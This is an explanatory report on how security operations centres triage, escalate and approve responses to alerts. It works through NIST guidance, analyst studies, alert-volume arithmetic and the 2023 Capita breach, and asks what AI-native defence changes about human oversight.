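# Human-in-the-loop cybersecurity: triage, escalation, approval and accountability, and what AI-native defence changes

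## How security operations work and where people decide

Security operations is the daily work of monitoring an organisation's computer systems for signs of intrusion and dealing with intrusions when they occur. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that does this monitoring, investigates warnings and starts the response. Some organisations staff their own SOC and others hire an outside firm. For decades the work has kept a human in the loop. Software collects evidence and raises warnings, while people judge the warnings, escalate the serious ones, approve any response that would disrupt the business, and answer for the result. Vendors now sell AI systems that investigate warnings, decide what they mean and act on them, taking over some decisions that people used to make.

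The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, publishes a widely used description of the older arrangement. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the second, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012). Both apply mainly to US federal agencies and are optional for private organisations.

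### One login, from log entry to review

The following example is invented, including its times and counts. At 02:14 on a Tuesday, just after eleven failed attempts, someone signs in to a payroll clerk's account from a computer in a country where the company has no staff. The sign-in service logs the account, address, time and outcome of each attempt. Each log entry records an event, which Nelson and colleagues define as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. Their examples include login attempts. Almost all events are harmless, and nobody reads them one by one.

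The log also goes to the company's SIEM (security information and event management), software that gathers logs from many systems, correlates them and raises alerts, which are warnings about events. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the national signals intelligence and cyber security agency, a SIEM queries the stored logs on a schedule or when an analyst asks, and returns dashboards, reports or alerts. One of this company's queries looks for a run of failed logins followed by a success from an unfamiliar address. At 02:16 it finds a match and the SIEM raises an alert, which means only that something deserves a look. Cichonski and colleagues list repeated failed logins from an unfamiliar remote system as an indicator, their word for a sign that an incident may have occurred or may be under way.

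An analyst on the night shift now begins triage, which means deciding whether the alert is real, how serious it is and what to handle first. The clerk might be on holiday and struggling with a new password. One log is rarely enough to tell, because a firewall log may hold the source address while an application log holds the username, so the analyst has to compare the two. The analyst also opens the endpoint tool, a program on each of the network's endpoints (its laptops, servers and other machines) that records what runs there and can cut the machine off on command. It shows that an unknown program has been running on the clerk's office laptop since the previous afternoon, and the staff calendar lists the clerk as at home.

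That is enough to declare an incident, a confirmed or imminent breach of security or policy. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations set their criteria for an incident beforehand and weigh known false positives (alerts about legitimate activity) before declaring one. They also recommend ranking incidents by risk instead of order of arrival, and suggest factors such as how critical the affected system is, what data is exposed and how far the intruder has got. A stranger inside a payroll account ranks high on all three. The analyst records the incident as an account takeover and hands it to a more senior colleague, who becomes the incident lead.

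The next step is containment, which means stopping the incident from spreading. The lead can disable the account, isolate the laptop or take the payroll system offline. Disabling the account or isolating the laptop inconveniences one clerk, but taking payroll offline might leave the whole company unpaid that week. Isolating a machine can also cause damage. Cichonski and colleagues describe a malicious program that keeps contacting another machine and overwrites or encrypts the disk once the contact fails. The lead disables the account and isolates the laptop at once, but phones the finance director before doing anything to the payroll system.

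To carry out the first two steps, the lead starts a playbook, a written or programmed sequence of steps for a known type of incident. The company runs its playbooks on a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which carries out the steps across other tools. A SIEM finds and reports suspicious activity, but only a SOAR responds automatically, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) uses the terms. Here the lead had to start the playbook. The company could instead have set the alert to trigger it, which would have disabled the account at 02:16, before anyone had looked at the alert.

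By morning staff have moved on to eradication and recovery. They remove the unknown program, look for traces of it on other machines, rebuild the laptop from a clean copy, reset passwords and watch the restored systems for a while. It is easy to skimp on the search of other machines, and Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let the incident continue elsewhere unnoticed. A few days later everyone involved meets to review what happened, when, and what they would do differently, and someone writes the report. Cichonski and colleagues call learning from the incident one of the most important parts of incident response and the part that teams most often leave out.

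### The life cycle, and why NIST redrew it

The 2012 guide divides this work into a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Teams often return to an earlier phase, for example when staff cleaning one machine find signs of infection on another and go back to analysis. The team uses what it learns in the last phase to prepare for future incidents.

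In April 2025, Revision 3 replaced the four phases of incident response with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general catalogue of what a security programme should achieve. Govern (strategy and policy), Identify (knowledge of the organisation's risks) and Protect (safeguards) prepare for incidents. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself. Improvement, a category within Identify, collects lessons from all six functions.

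| Phase in 2012 | In the login example | Functions in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Writing the SIEM query, the playbook and the incident criteria | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | The alert, the triage and the declaration | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Disabling the account, isolating and rebuilding the laptop | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
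| Post-incident activity | The meeting and the report | Identify (Improvement) |

The right-hand column follows Nelson and colleagues' mapping, which is approximate. For example, their own detailed recommendations put the triage of incident reports under Respond, while the older guide treats ranking incidents as part of analysis.

NIST made the change because incidents themselves have changed. In 2012, by the agency's account, they were fairly rare and narrow in scope, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two, so the work could be a separate team's intermittent activity. Incidents now come often, do far more damage and can take weeks or months to recover from, so NIST advises sharing lessons as soon as someone learns them instead of waiting until the incident is over. Nelson and colleagues also judged it no longer feasible to keep detailed handling instructions current in a single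 static document, and Revision 3 mostly leaves them out. The superseded guide still covers more fully how a person examines an alert or chooses a containment measure.

### Three assumptions

Neither revision argues that people must make the decisions. The procedures mostly take it for granted, in three places.

The first assumption is that a person evaluates the threat. Cichonski and colleagues tell analysts to validate intrusion-detection alerts by hand, either by closely reading the supporting data or by getting related data from other sources. They say that deciding whether an event is an incident is sometimes a matter of judgement, and they think a team of experienced staff can resolve ambiguous evidence better than any technical product. In Revision 3, incident handlers still verify that an incident has occurred. It also recommends that detection technologies automatically report the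 incidents "that they have confirmed", which implies that software does some of the confirming.

The second is that a person approves the response. The 2012 guide describes decision-making as an essential part of containment, giving the examples of shutting down or disconnecting a system. It says policy should state the response team's authority to disconnect or confiscate equipment. Nelson and colleagues keep that requirement and add that an organisation's leaders may decide on high-impact actions, such as shutting down critical services, though they also allow some automatic containment.

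Third, someone is accountable, which means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain a decision and bear its consequences. In the 2012 guide, this means that handlers timestamp every step they take, and date and sign every document about the incident. Where possible, they work in pairs so that one can keep the record while the other does the technical work. Revision 3 follows the Cybersecurity Framework and holds the organisation's leadership responsible and accountable for cybersecurity risk.

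These assumptions depend on one another. A finance director who agrees to take payroll offline relies on the analyst's reading of the logs. If software produced that reading, the director is approving a judgement that no colleague made and that the director may be unable to check, so the signature on the report is worth less.

### What was already automatic

The older model was already partly automated. Cichonski and colleagues wrote in 2012 that an organisation may record millions of possible signs of incidents in a day, and that software has to do the first analysis and select events for human review. People therefore judged only the events that software had selected. Software also acted without human approval. Antivirus programs stopped malicious files from infecting a machine, spam filters kept messages out of mailboxes and firewalls refused connections. SOAR platforms later extended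 this to sequences of actions across several tools. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a playbook that isolates the source of an event in the network, and adds that such actions complement human responders and do not replace them.

People stayed in charge of these tools because someone had made the decision beforehand. An administrator wrote the firewall rule, an engineer wrote the playbook, and a vendor's researchers wrote the signature that the antivirus program used to recognise a file. Spam filters are one exception, since they have long relied on statistical models trained on examples, and no person wrote the exact test a message failed. But the action that followed was fixed, and the filter could only divert the message. Anyone who wanted to know why a machine had lost its connection could in principle find the rule, and usually the person who had approved it.

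### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over an action as it happens. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, software acts within preset limits while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, software acts and people find out afterwards or not at all. In the login example, a SOAR that prepares the account lock and waits for an analyst to approve it has a human in the loop. If it locks the account immediately while an analyst watches and can cancel, the human is on the loop. If it locks the account and people learn of it only from a weekly summary, the human is out of the loop.

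The same phrases appear in the debate on autonomous weapons, as the legal writing cited in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) shows, but usage there is looser. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) give the person in the loop complete control to start or stop the automation, and the person on the loop control only over its planning. LASR's *Human in the loop (HITL)*, an explainer from a British centre for AI security research, applies "in the loop" to anyone who can supervise, intervene or override, which includes most of what others call "on the loop". Security vendors are no stricter. One of them, D3 Security, complains in its glossary entry *What Is Human in the Loop?* that the phrase means a real approval gate at one company and a rubber stamp after the fact at another.

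Even with fixed definitions, whether a human is in the loop depends on which action is meant. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, gives the example of a pilot who identifies a hostile aircraft and releases a missile, which then finds and steers to the target with its own radar. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. Similarly, if an incident lead approves "contain this intrusion" and software then picks which accounts to disable and which servers to isolate, nobody has approved those choices individually. A claim that a product keeps a human in the loop is therefore hard to assess until the vendor says which action the human approves.

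Automated software follows fixed rules, whereas autonomous software chooses among actions, including in situations the rules don't cover. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, takes this distinction from robotics and argues that security marketing blurs it, which could lead buyers to relax their oversight of a tool that cannot handle unexpected situations. His main example is XBOW, an AI system that looks for security flaws in other people's software. Its makers advertised it as fully autonomous and needing no human input, yet their own security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches has a stake in the argument, since his firm builds a competing system. He also counts any point at which a person can veto as "in the loop", a wider use than the one above. He writes mostly about attack tools, but the distinction between automation and autonomy also holds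 up well for defence.

A system's autonomy is separate from whether a person must approve its actions. A firewall rule blocks a connection without approval, but it has no autonomy. An AI system that chooses how to investigate, decides on a remedy and then waits for a person to approve it has considerable autonomy and still has a human in the loop. In the older model, software could act without approval only by following fixed rules, and a person had to approve anything more open-ended before it took effect. That model does not cover software that chooses its own action and carries it out without approval.

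### "AI-native"

This newer kind of defence is usually called "AI-native", which is largely a vendors' term. EM360Tech (2026), a vendor-linked market paper, announces "AI-native MDR" as a new category. MDR (managed detection and response) is a service in which an outside firm watches a client's systems and deals with intrusions. The paper's version combines AI agents with human oversight, so the label by itself does not mean that software acts without approval. The same is true of the related label "agentic". In Elastic's *What is an agentic security operations platform?*, a vendor's explainer, AI agents handle everything from collecting data to carrying out the response, but human analysts keep final judgement and approval authority.

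No standards body appears to have defined "AI-native" for security operations yet. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has come closest. Its *Study of concepts, characteristics and definitions of artificial intelligence native telecommunication networks* (2025), produced by a focus group, reports that there is still no consensus on the term's scope and proposes candidate definitions. Under one of them, an AI-native telecommunication network has AI as a core component throughout its life, from design to maintenance. The definition does not specify who must approve an action, and a note to it lists humans among the things outside the network that interact with it.

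In this report, AI-native defence means defence in which AI systems investigate, decide and act by default, while people set limits and handle exceptions. A SOAR playbook doesn't meet this definition even when it runs unattended, because the people who wrote it made the decisions. A product in which AI does all the investigating but an analyst must approve every action doesn't meet it either, even if the vendor calls it AI-native.

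## How analysts decide which alerts matter

The analyst in the payroll example had one alert to think about. On an ordinary shift, the same analyst has a queue of alerts, most of them harmless, and must choose which to open first and how long to spend on each. Many SOCs divide their analysts into tiers to handle the queue.

### The tiers

Tier 1 analysts watch the alert queue and do the initial investigation. They hand a case to tier 2 when it falls outside their responsibilities or beyond their skill, according to the interview study *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019). Tier 2 analysts read the tier 1 report, work out how far the attack has spread, and may block the activity or deactivate an account. Tier 3 analysts do specialist work such as forensics and threat hunting, the search for intruders who have not triggered an alert.

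| Tier | Receives | Checks | Decides | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New alerts | Raw events, the machine's role, the user, similar past alerts | Whether the activity is harmless | Suspicious or unclear cases, with notes |
| 2 | Cases from tier 1 | Which systems the attack has reached | Whether to block, disable or keep watching | Cases that need a specialist |
| 3 | Hard cases, and leads of its own | Forensic evidence, traces that no alert caught | How the intruder got in and what else is affected | Findings, often as new detection rules |

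Many teams are too small to divide the work into tiers. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an industry survey that the security vendor Elastic distributes, found that a fully staffed SOC most commonly has 2 to 10 people and that 79% of SOCs run around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so ten people working 40 hours each can keep only two or three on duty at a time, and those on duty do the work of more than one tier. Other SOCs are staffed almost entirely at tier 1. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study based on about fourteen months inside a university's SOC, describes a team of two managers, two full-time analysts and 10 to 20 student analysts, who were there partly to learn the trade.

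Some SOCs have no tiers and expect each analyst to handle a case alone. One analyst, who wanted to phase tiers out, told Kokulu and colleagues that tiered SOCs restrict what the lower tiers can see in case they make a mistake. But tier 1 analysts then can't use the restricted logs to rule out alerts.

### One alert, from queue to verdict

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) uses six cases from a working SOC. In one, the SIEM had raised 15 alerts for port scanning, in which one machine tries many network ports on other machines to see which ones answer. Intruders do this to find their next target. The alerts were based on 2,034 events logged over four hours.

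An analyst starts with the raw events. The scanning came from an address inside the company and the firewall had let it through, so either an intruder was already inside or the company was deliberately scanning its own network. The analyst then looks up the address in the asset database, a list of machines with their roles and owners. It belonged to a server running Nessus, a program that scans a network for weaknesses so staff can fix them, and the scan was scheduled. The analyst closes the case and writes down why. If the address had belonged to a clerk's laptop, the same 2,034 events would have pointed to an intruder, and the case would have gone to tier 2.

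The number of events is a poor guide to whether an alert is real. The two cases in the set that involved actual malware were based on two events each.

Analysts reach one of several verdicts on an alert. Analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) separated false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened, from benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched activity that was legitimate. The Nessus scan was a benign trigger. One interviewee described false alarms from a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alert for an attack that smuggles such commands into a website. An alert can also correctly identify an attack that failed. If the attack may have succeeded, the analyst rates its severity and passes the alert on.

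People usually count both false alarms and benign triggers as false positives, but they need different fixes. An engineer can rewrite the bad rule behind a false alarm, but a benign trigger needs an exception, such as "ignore scans from this server". An intruder who takes over that server can then scan unnoticed.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if attacks are rare, as Axelsson (2000) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Suppose a network carries 100,000 sessions (continuous connections) a day, of which 10 are malicious, and the detector raises an alert on 99% of malicious sessions and 1% of harmless ones.

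- Real alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 = 999.9
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.9) = 0.0098, or about 1%

The same calculation in general form is Bayes' theorem, where P(alert | attack) is the detection rate and P(alert | harmless) is the false-positive rate:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(harmless) × P(alert | harmless)]

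Most people guess much higher than 1% because they think of the detector's 99% and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Improving the detection rate barely raises the share of alerts that are real. If the detector caught all ten attacks, that share would still be about 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to about half. Axelsson's own example is a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions that each leave ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion there would still need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

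Real SOCs can be worse off than the worked example. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured network alerts at a single SOC. A later research survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), puts the share of daily alerts linked to true attacks there at about 0.01%, one-hundredth of the share in the example. The share varies a lot from place to place. Among the analysts Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed, one found 1 real threat in every 100 alerts investigated and another found 50 in every 200. The "99%" in that study's title is one lead analyst's estimate. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of it to benign triggers, so it does not measure how often tools misfire.

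A second check that uses different evidence can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose each of the 1,010 alerts goes through another test that is also right 99% of the time, and the two tests err independently. About 20 alerts would remain, half of them real. SIEM correlation rules work on this principle. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they trusted an alert more when several sources supported it. Triage by a person is also a second check, and a good one when the analyst consults information the detector didn't use, such as the asset database.

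### More alerts than hours

If a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, close to the total above, and analysts spend 20 minutes checking each one, they need about 333 hours a day. At six productive hours per analyst, that requires about 56 analysts on duty every day, or 78 on the payroll if each works five days in seven.

A team of ten has 60 hours a day, enough to open 180 of its 1,000 alerts. The other 820 go unread. If the team chose alerts at random, it would expect to see about two of the day's ten real ones. Opening every alert would leave 3.6 minutes for each, barely enough to compare two logs.

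SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) includes a similar calculation. SANS is a security training company, and TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which argues for SOCs that combine people and AI. It calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day, at 10 minutes each, would need nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. If each analyst had six productive hours a day, the figure would be 125. The paper also says that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace. The staffing figures follow from the inputs, but the sponsor's interest is a reason to treat the two-thirds figure with some care.

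The number of alerts a SOC has depends partly on the stage at which they are counted. Nearly half of the 20 practitioners whom Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed received fewer than 5,000 a day. Those who received more than 100,000 worked in large enterprises with fewer than 20 analysts. Each analyst would have about four seconds per alert in a six-hour day, which is too little time to read it. But the survey counted alerts from individual tools, before a SIEM had combined them, and most of those alerts never reach a person.

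Raising a rule's alert threshold, for instance from 5 failed logins to 20, would reduce false positives, but it would also have suppressed the alert on the payroll clerk's account, which followed 11 failures. A manager told Kokulu and colleagues that he could eliminate every false positive but would then miss some real attacks. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on the design of detection rules, reports that researchers disagree about whether the bigger problem is attacks that no rule covers or unspecific rules that waste analysts' time.

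The table compares two settings for the same 100,000 sessions and team of ten. The rates are invented, and the team opens alerts at random.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed false-positive rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Assumed detection rate | 99% | 70% |
| Alerts a day | 1,010 | 207 |
| Attacks that raise no alert | 0.1 | 3 |
| Alerts the team can read | 180 | 180 |
| Real alerts among those it reads | about 2 | about 6 |

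On these numbers, the team finds more attacks with the less sensitive detector, because an alert helps little if nobody opens it. But three attacks a day then raise no alert, so analysts can't come back to them later. A team with enough analysts to handle the low threshold would do better to keep it. Ranking alerts by how likely they are to be real attacks makes the choice easier, but someone still has to decide where in the queue to stop reading.

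### Alert fatigue

People who handle too many false alerts stop taking alerts seriously. Axelsson expected this in 2000, though he found no experiments on people who monitor computer intrusions. He drew instead on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, and judged from them that most operators would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

Ndichu and colleagues say a SOC has alert fatigue when one or more of three measures exceeds what it can tolerate: the share of alerts that get no decision, the false-positive rate, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. This definition covers two different problems, an overloaded queue and a tired analyst. The evidence for the second is thinner, because the paper relies on analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports for the decline in accuracy.

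Analysts reportedly cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming the queue by severity, and relying on the score that the tool assigns. An analyst with 100 alerts and six hours to review them has to take some shortcut of this kind. But an intruder who keeps to activity that tools score as minor will benefit from it.

The 2013 data theft at the US retailer Target is a standard example of analysts failing to act on a real alert. A newly installed $1.6 million detection tool spotted the malware, and a SOC in Bangalore passed the alert to the main SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have distrusted the alert. Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons are unknown, which seems the safer reading.

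Pressure can also lead analysts to pass on too many alerts. Some of the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed worked for firms that monitor other companies' networks. They described coworkers who reported nearly everything to the customer for fear of looking incompetent or incurring a fine. This clears the analyst's queue but leaves the customer to do the triage.

### How good the verdicts are

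In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues tested how well analysts judge alerts. They gave their six cases to 12 full-time analysts at the SOC the cases came from, which is in a German-speaking country. The analysts had their usual tools, no AI, and 30 minutes for all six cases. For each case, they had to say whether the alert was true or false and explain why in their own words.

They got 60 of the 72 verdicts right, or 83%, but an analyst who called every alert false would have scored 67%, because four of the six cases were false positives. The correct verdict in one case is also in doubt. The researchers scored an alert about routine Windows traffic as a false positive, yet they write in a footnote that the machine should never have sent that traffic and call the alert a true alarm. If the footnote is right, the score falls to 75%.

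The explanations were much worse than the verdicts, and only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts came with a correct reason. Some analysts just repeated the name of the alert, and several said they lacked information that was in the logs or the asset database. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations, and one participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest. The three best performers cross-checked the SIEM against the asset database and looked for related patterns.

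Moosmann and colleagues conclude that analysts judge largely by intuition or cannot put their reasoning into words. The five-minute limit per case may explain part of this result, since it left analysts little time to write. The study also covers only one SOC. The finding still matters for the finance director in the payroll example, who has to rely on an analyst's account of the logs.

If analysts erred 17% of the time on real and false alerts alike, then out of the 1,010 alerts in the worked example they would dismiss about two of the ten real ones and pass on about 170 harmless ones. Tier 2 would still have to find about eight real alerts among roughly 180.

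### Analysts, managers and turnover

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 8 analysts and 10 managers from six industries and found that false positives bothered them less than researchers had assumed. Fifteen of the 18 did not consider them a major issue. All of them corrected false positives by hand as they came up. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The two results are compatible, because people can see false positives often and still keep them under control. Both samples are small, and both teams recruited partly through people they already knew.

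Analysts and managers disagreed about automation and measurement. Of the managers who answered, 78% thought their SOC had too little automation, compared with 33% of the analysts. One analyst complained that management cared more about automation than about the work and did not notice the loss of quality. Half of the analysts thought their SOC's performance measures were poor, compared with 10% of managers. Managers mostly used quantitative measures, such as the number of tickets closed and average response time. The analysts had a point, because a hasty verdict adds as much to the count of closed tickets as a careful one.

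Across the 18 interviews, the most common complaint was that people could not see all the machines on their network. Of those who answered, 71% of analysts and 60% of managers raised it. The problem has persisted. Security MEA's *24% of Cyber Leaders Cite Visibility Gaps as Top SOC Challenge* reports on the 2026 SANS survey of 444 practitioners and 69 senior executives, in which more executives chose lack of visibility as their biggest barrier than chose staffing.

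Staffing is still a serious worry. SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 SOC Survey* (2026), which the security vendor Horizon3.ai distributes, calls skilled staff the top operational challenge. Of the executives surveyed, 36% described management's relationship with SOC staff as insufficient or absent, which is about 25 people if all 69 answered. SANS predicts high turnover as a result, but it infers this from the executives' answers, not from a count of people leaving. In the 2025 survey, Crowley reports that the most common tenure was three to five years, and 62% of respondents said their organisation did too little to keep its best people.

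### What the counts leave out

Experienced analysts take their knowledge of the organisation with them when they leave. Alahmadi and colleagues collected several examples of analysts using such knowledge to settle alerts. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company until someone found out that the customer had just bought that company. An analyst puzzled by a network that went silent on Fridays learned to check the customer's working week, which differs in places such as Dubai.

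Planned changes cause much of the confusion. One SOC saw a flood of unusual network traffic and asked the networking team at the next desks, who couldn't explain it either. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling either team. An outside firm has even more difficulty because it knows only what the customer chooses to share. One engineer at a SOC that worked under security classifications said an analyst might never be allowed to see a diagram of the network they were defending.

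An organisation could write much of this down in an up-to-date asset list and a calendar of changes, which software could then use too. The rest is harder to record. In one of Moosmann and colleagues' cases, alerts fired on traffic that a firewall rule allowed specifically for software developers. Eleven of the 12 analysts correctly called it harmless, but only one could explain why, and some said it simply felt normal.

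## How incidents are escalated, and whether escalation is fast enough

Once an analyst decides that an alert is real, someone else usually has to act on it. In the payroll example, escalation took one step because a more senior colleague was available. Larger incidents need more people, some of whom are asleep, and the intruder keeps working while the analyst tries to reach them.

In Revision 3, Nelson and colleagues distinguish escalating an incident, which means bringing more resources, skill or urgency to it, from elevating it, which means involving a higher level of management. Either can happen without the other. Calling in a malware specialist escalates an incident without elevating it. Telling the chief executive that customer data may have leaked elevates the incident, even if nobody new joins the technical work. In everyday usage, and in NIST's 2012 guide, "escalation" covers both.

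### Severity scales

How far to escalate depends on how bad the incident is. Cichonski and colleagues suggest rating it on three scales.

| Scale | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | None | All users still have all services |
| | Low | All users still have the critical services, but less efficiently |
| | Medium | Some users have lost a critical service |
| | High | All users have lost at least one critical service |
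| Information impact | None | Nobody took, changed or deleted anything |
| | Privacy breach | Someone saw or took sensitive personal data |
| | Proprietary breach | Someone saw or took confidential business information |
| | Integrity loss | Someone changed or deleted sensitive information |
| Recoverability | Regular | Recovery time is predictable with existing resources |
| | Supplemented | Recovery time is predictable with extra resources |
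| | Extended | Recovery time is unpredictable and needs outside help |
| | Not recoverable | Recovery is impossible, for example because stolen data is public |

An incident can belong to several of the information categories at once. The break-in to the payroll clerk's account has a low functional impact because the company can still pay its staff. If the intruder opened the payroll records, it is also a privacy breach. Recovery is regular unless the intruder publishes the records, which makes it impossible. Handlers should also consider the future functional impact if nobody contains the incident, which here could leave the company unable to pay anyone.

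A more severe rating doesn't always mean a faster response. Cichonski and colleagues consider an incident with high functional impact that is easy to recover from the ideal candidate for immediate action. When stolen data is already public, the response team can do little about it immediately, and may hand part of the work to a more senior group that plans how to notify the people affected and prevent another breach.

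The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates cyber defence for US civilian agencies, combines these ratings into a single score. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in effect from April 2017, set out seven levels:

| Level | Colour | Expected effect on the country |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, negligible | White | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |
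| Baseline, minor | Blue | Highly unlikely to do harm |
| Low | Green | Unlikely to do harm |
| Medium | Yellow | May do harm |
| High | Orange | Likely to do demonstrable harm |
| Severe | Red | Likely to do significant harm |
| Emergency | Black | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, stable government or lives |

"Harm" here covers public health and safety, national and economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties and, at most levels, public confidence. The score uses the three NIST scales and five other factors, including who the attacker is and where in the network the activity was. Locations range from the outer edge of the business network to safety systems such as fire suppression. An agency sends its best estimate within an hour of identifying the incident and corrects it later, and CISA returns a rating within another hour. If the rating is orange or above,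 CISA suggests that the agency declare a major incident, but the agency makes the final decision.

The payroll break-in would probably get a baseline rating on this scale, even though it is serious for the company. CISA measures harm to the country, so a private firm that copied its levels would rate almost everything as minor.

Before anyone has looked at an alert, a tool assigns it its own priority, typically from P1 (critical) to P4 or P5. There is no common standard for which alert gets which priority, and each organisation decides for itself. The tool's rating is the first severity rating an analyst sees, and it determines how long the SOC has to respond.

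### The chain of calls

After rating the incident, the team notifies the people whose roles require them to know. Cichonski and colleagues list the head of information security, the chief information officer and the owner of the affected system. Depending on the case, the team also tells human resources, the legal department, public affairs or the police. The law sets deadlines for some notifications. The team should also prepare ways to communicate outside the usual channels, such as meeting in person or using paper, because an intruder who controls the company's email can read the plans for removing them.

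Organisations also decide in advance who may take an incident to each level. Under Cal Poly's *ITS Security Standard*, the incident response team can escalate to the IT groups involved and to the affected unit. Only the security managers or their delegates can escalate to the whole university or to outsiders.

Somebody then has to take charge of the incident. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider designating a lead for each incident, who often also looks after its records. Under a template hosted by NCTCOG, a council of local governments in Texas, the team must assess the case, classify it, and assign an owner and an "incident commander" within the initial response time. It must also email the customer the commander's phone number, a second contact for escalation and the time of the next update.

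Deadlines like this one need a rule for what happens when they pass. Cichonski and colleagues give such a rule for when someone doesn't answer a call, for example because of a dead phone or a family emergency. The caller repeats the call, waits "perhaps 15 minutes", and then calls someone more senior, such as the manager of the response team. If the manager doesn't answer within a set time either, the caller continues up the levels of management until someone responds.

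Analysts can also delay escalation by trying to solve the problem themselves first. In *Don't Wait to Escalate* (2024), the hospital group Houston Methodist instructs its IT staff to spend the first 15 minutes validating and escalating an issue before they try to solve it. On-call staff must answer a page within the same 15 minutes.

Whoever takes over the case needs to know what has already happened. Cichonski and colleagues want the case record to hold:

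- the current status, a summary and any related incidents
- the signs of intrusion and the evidence collected so far
- every action that any handler has taken
- the impact ratings and the contact details of those involved
- handlers' comments and the next steps

Nelson and colleagues add the expected time frame for each assigned action, which helps the next shift tell whether someone is still working on it or has forgotten it.

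### How escalation failed at Capita

In March 2023 an intruder stole the personal data of 6.6 million people from Capita, a British outsourcing company. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reconstructed the response in detail. These times come from the ICO's *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice*:

| March 2023 | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
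| 22 | 07:52 | An employee's device downloads a malicious file |
| 22 | 08:00 | The endpoint tool's detection produces a P2 (high) alert |
| 22 | about 08:50 | An automatic warning tells the SOC it has missed its response target |
| 22 | 12:21 | The intruder logs in with a domain administrator account, one of the most powerful on the network |
| 23 | 13:06 | The endpoint tool detects malware collecting passwords on the device |
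| 24 | 18:07 | The SOC quarantines the device |
| 28 | not given | Staff take three more devices offline |
| 29 | 09:22 | Capita starts its major-incident process |
| 29 | 17:26 | The intruder begins copying data out |
| 31 | 00:22 | The intruder begins deploying ransomware |

The detection tool raised an alert within ten minutes, and the timer went off when the response target was missed, but that warning went to the same SOC that had missed the target. NIST's rule also starts by trying the same person again, but after a short wait the case goes to someone more senior. Capita's SOC had little chance of catching up alone, because it was understaffed and had been well below its response targets for at least six months, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). A legal blog post, Inside Privacy's *ICO fines Capita 14 million over 2023 data breach*,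 reports that the SOC is understood to have had one analyst per shift.

Capita disputes that nothing happened for 58 hours. It told the ICO that its endpoint tool had stopped the suspicious process immediately. A person still had to isolate the laptop, and Capita said the SOC raised a ticket because it could not do this itself. The ICO found that Capita had not mentioned this in its earlier answers, and judged that it made little difference because the file had already run long enough to install two more malicious programs.

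The alert was probably rated too low as well. Capita said it did not at first connect the file with Qakbot, a known malware family, and that it escalated the alert after detecting password theft. Even then, 29 hours passed between that detection and the quarantine. By then the intruder had a foothold elsewhere, so isolating the first laptop could not remove it. Under the SOC's written procedure, analysts were supposed to find out how far the attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish whether anyone had.

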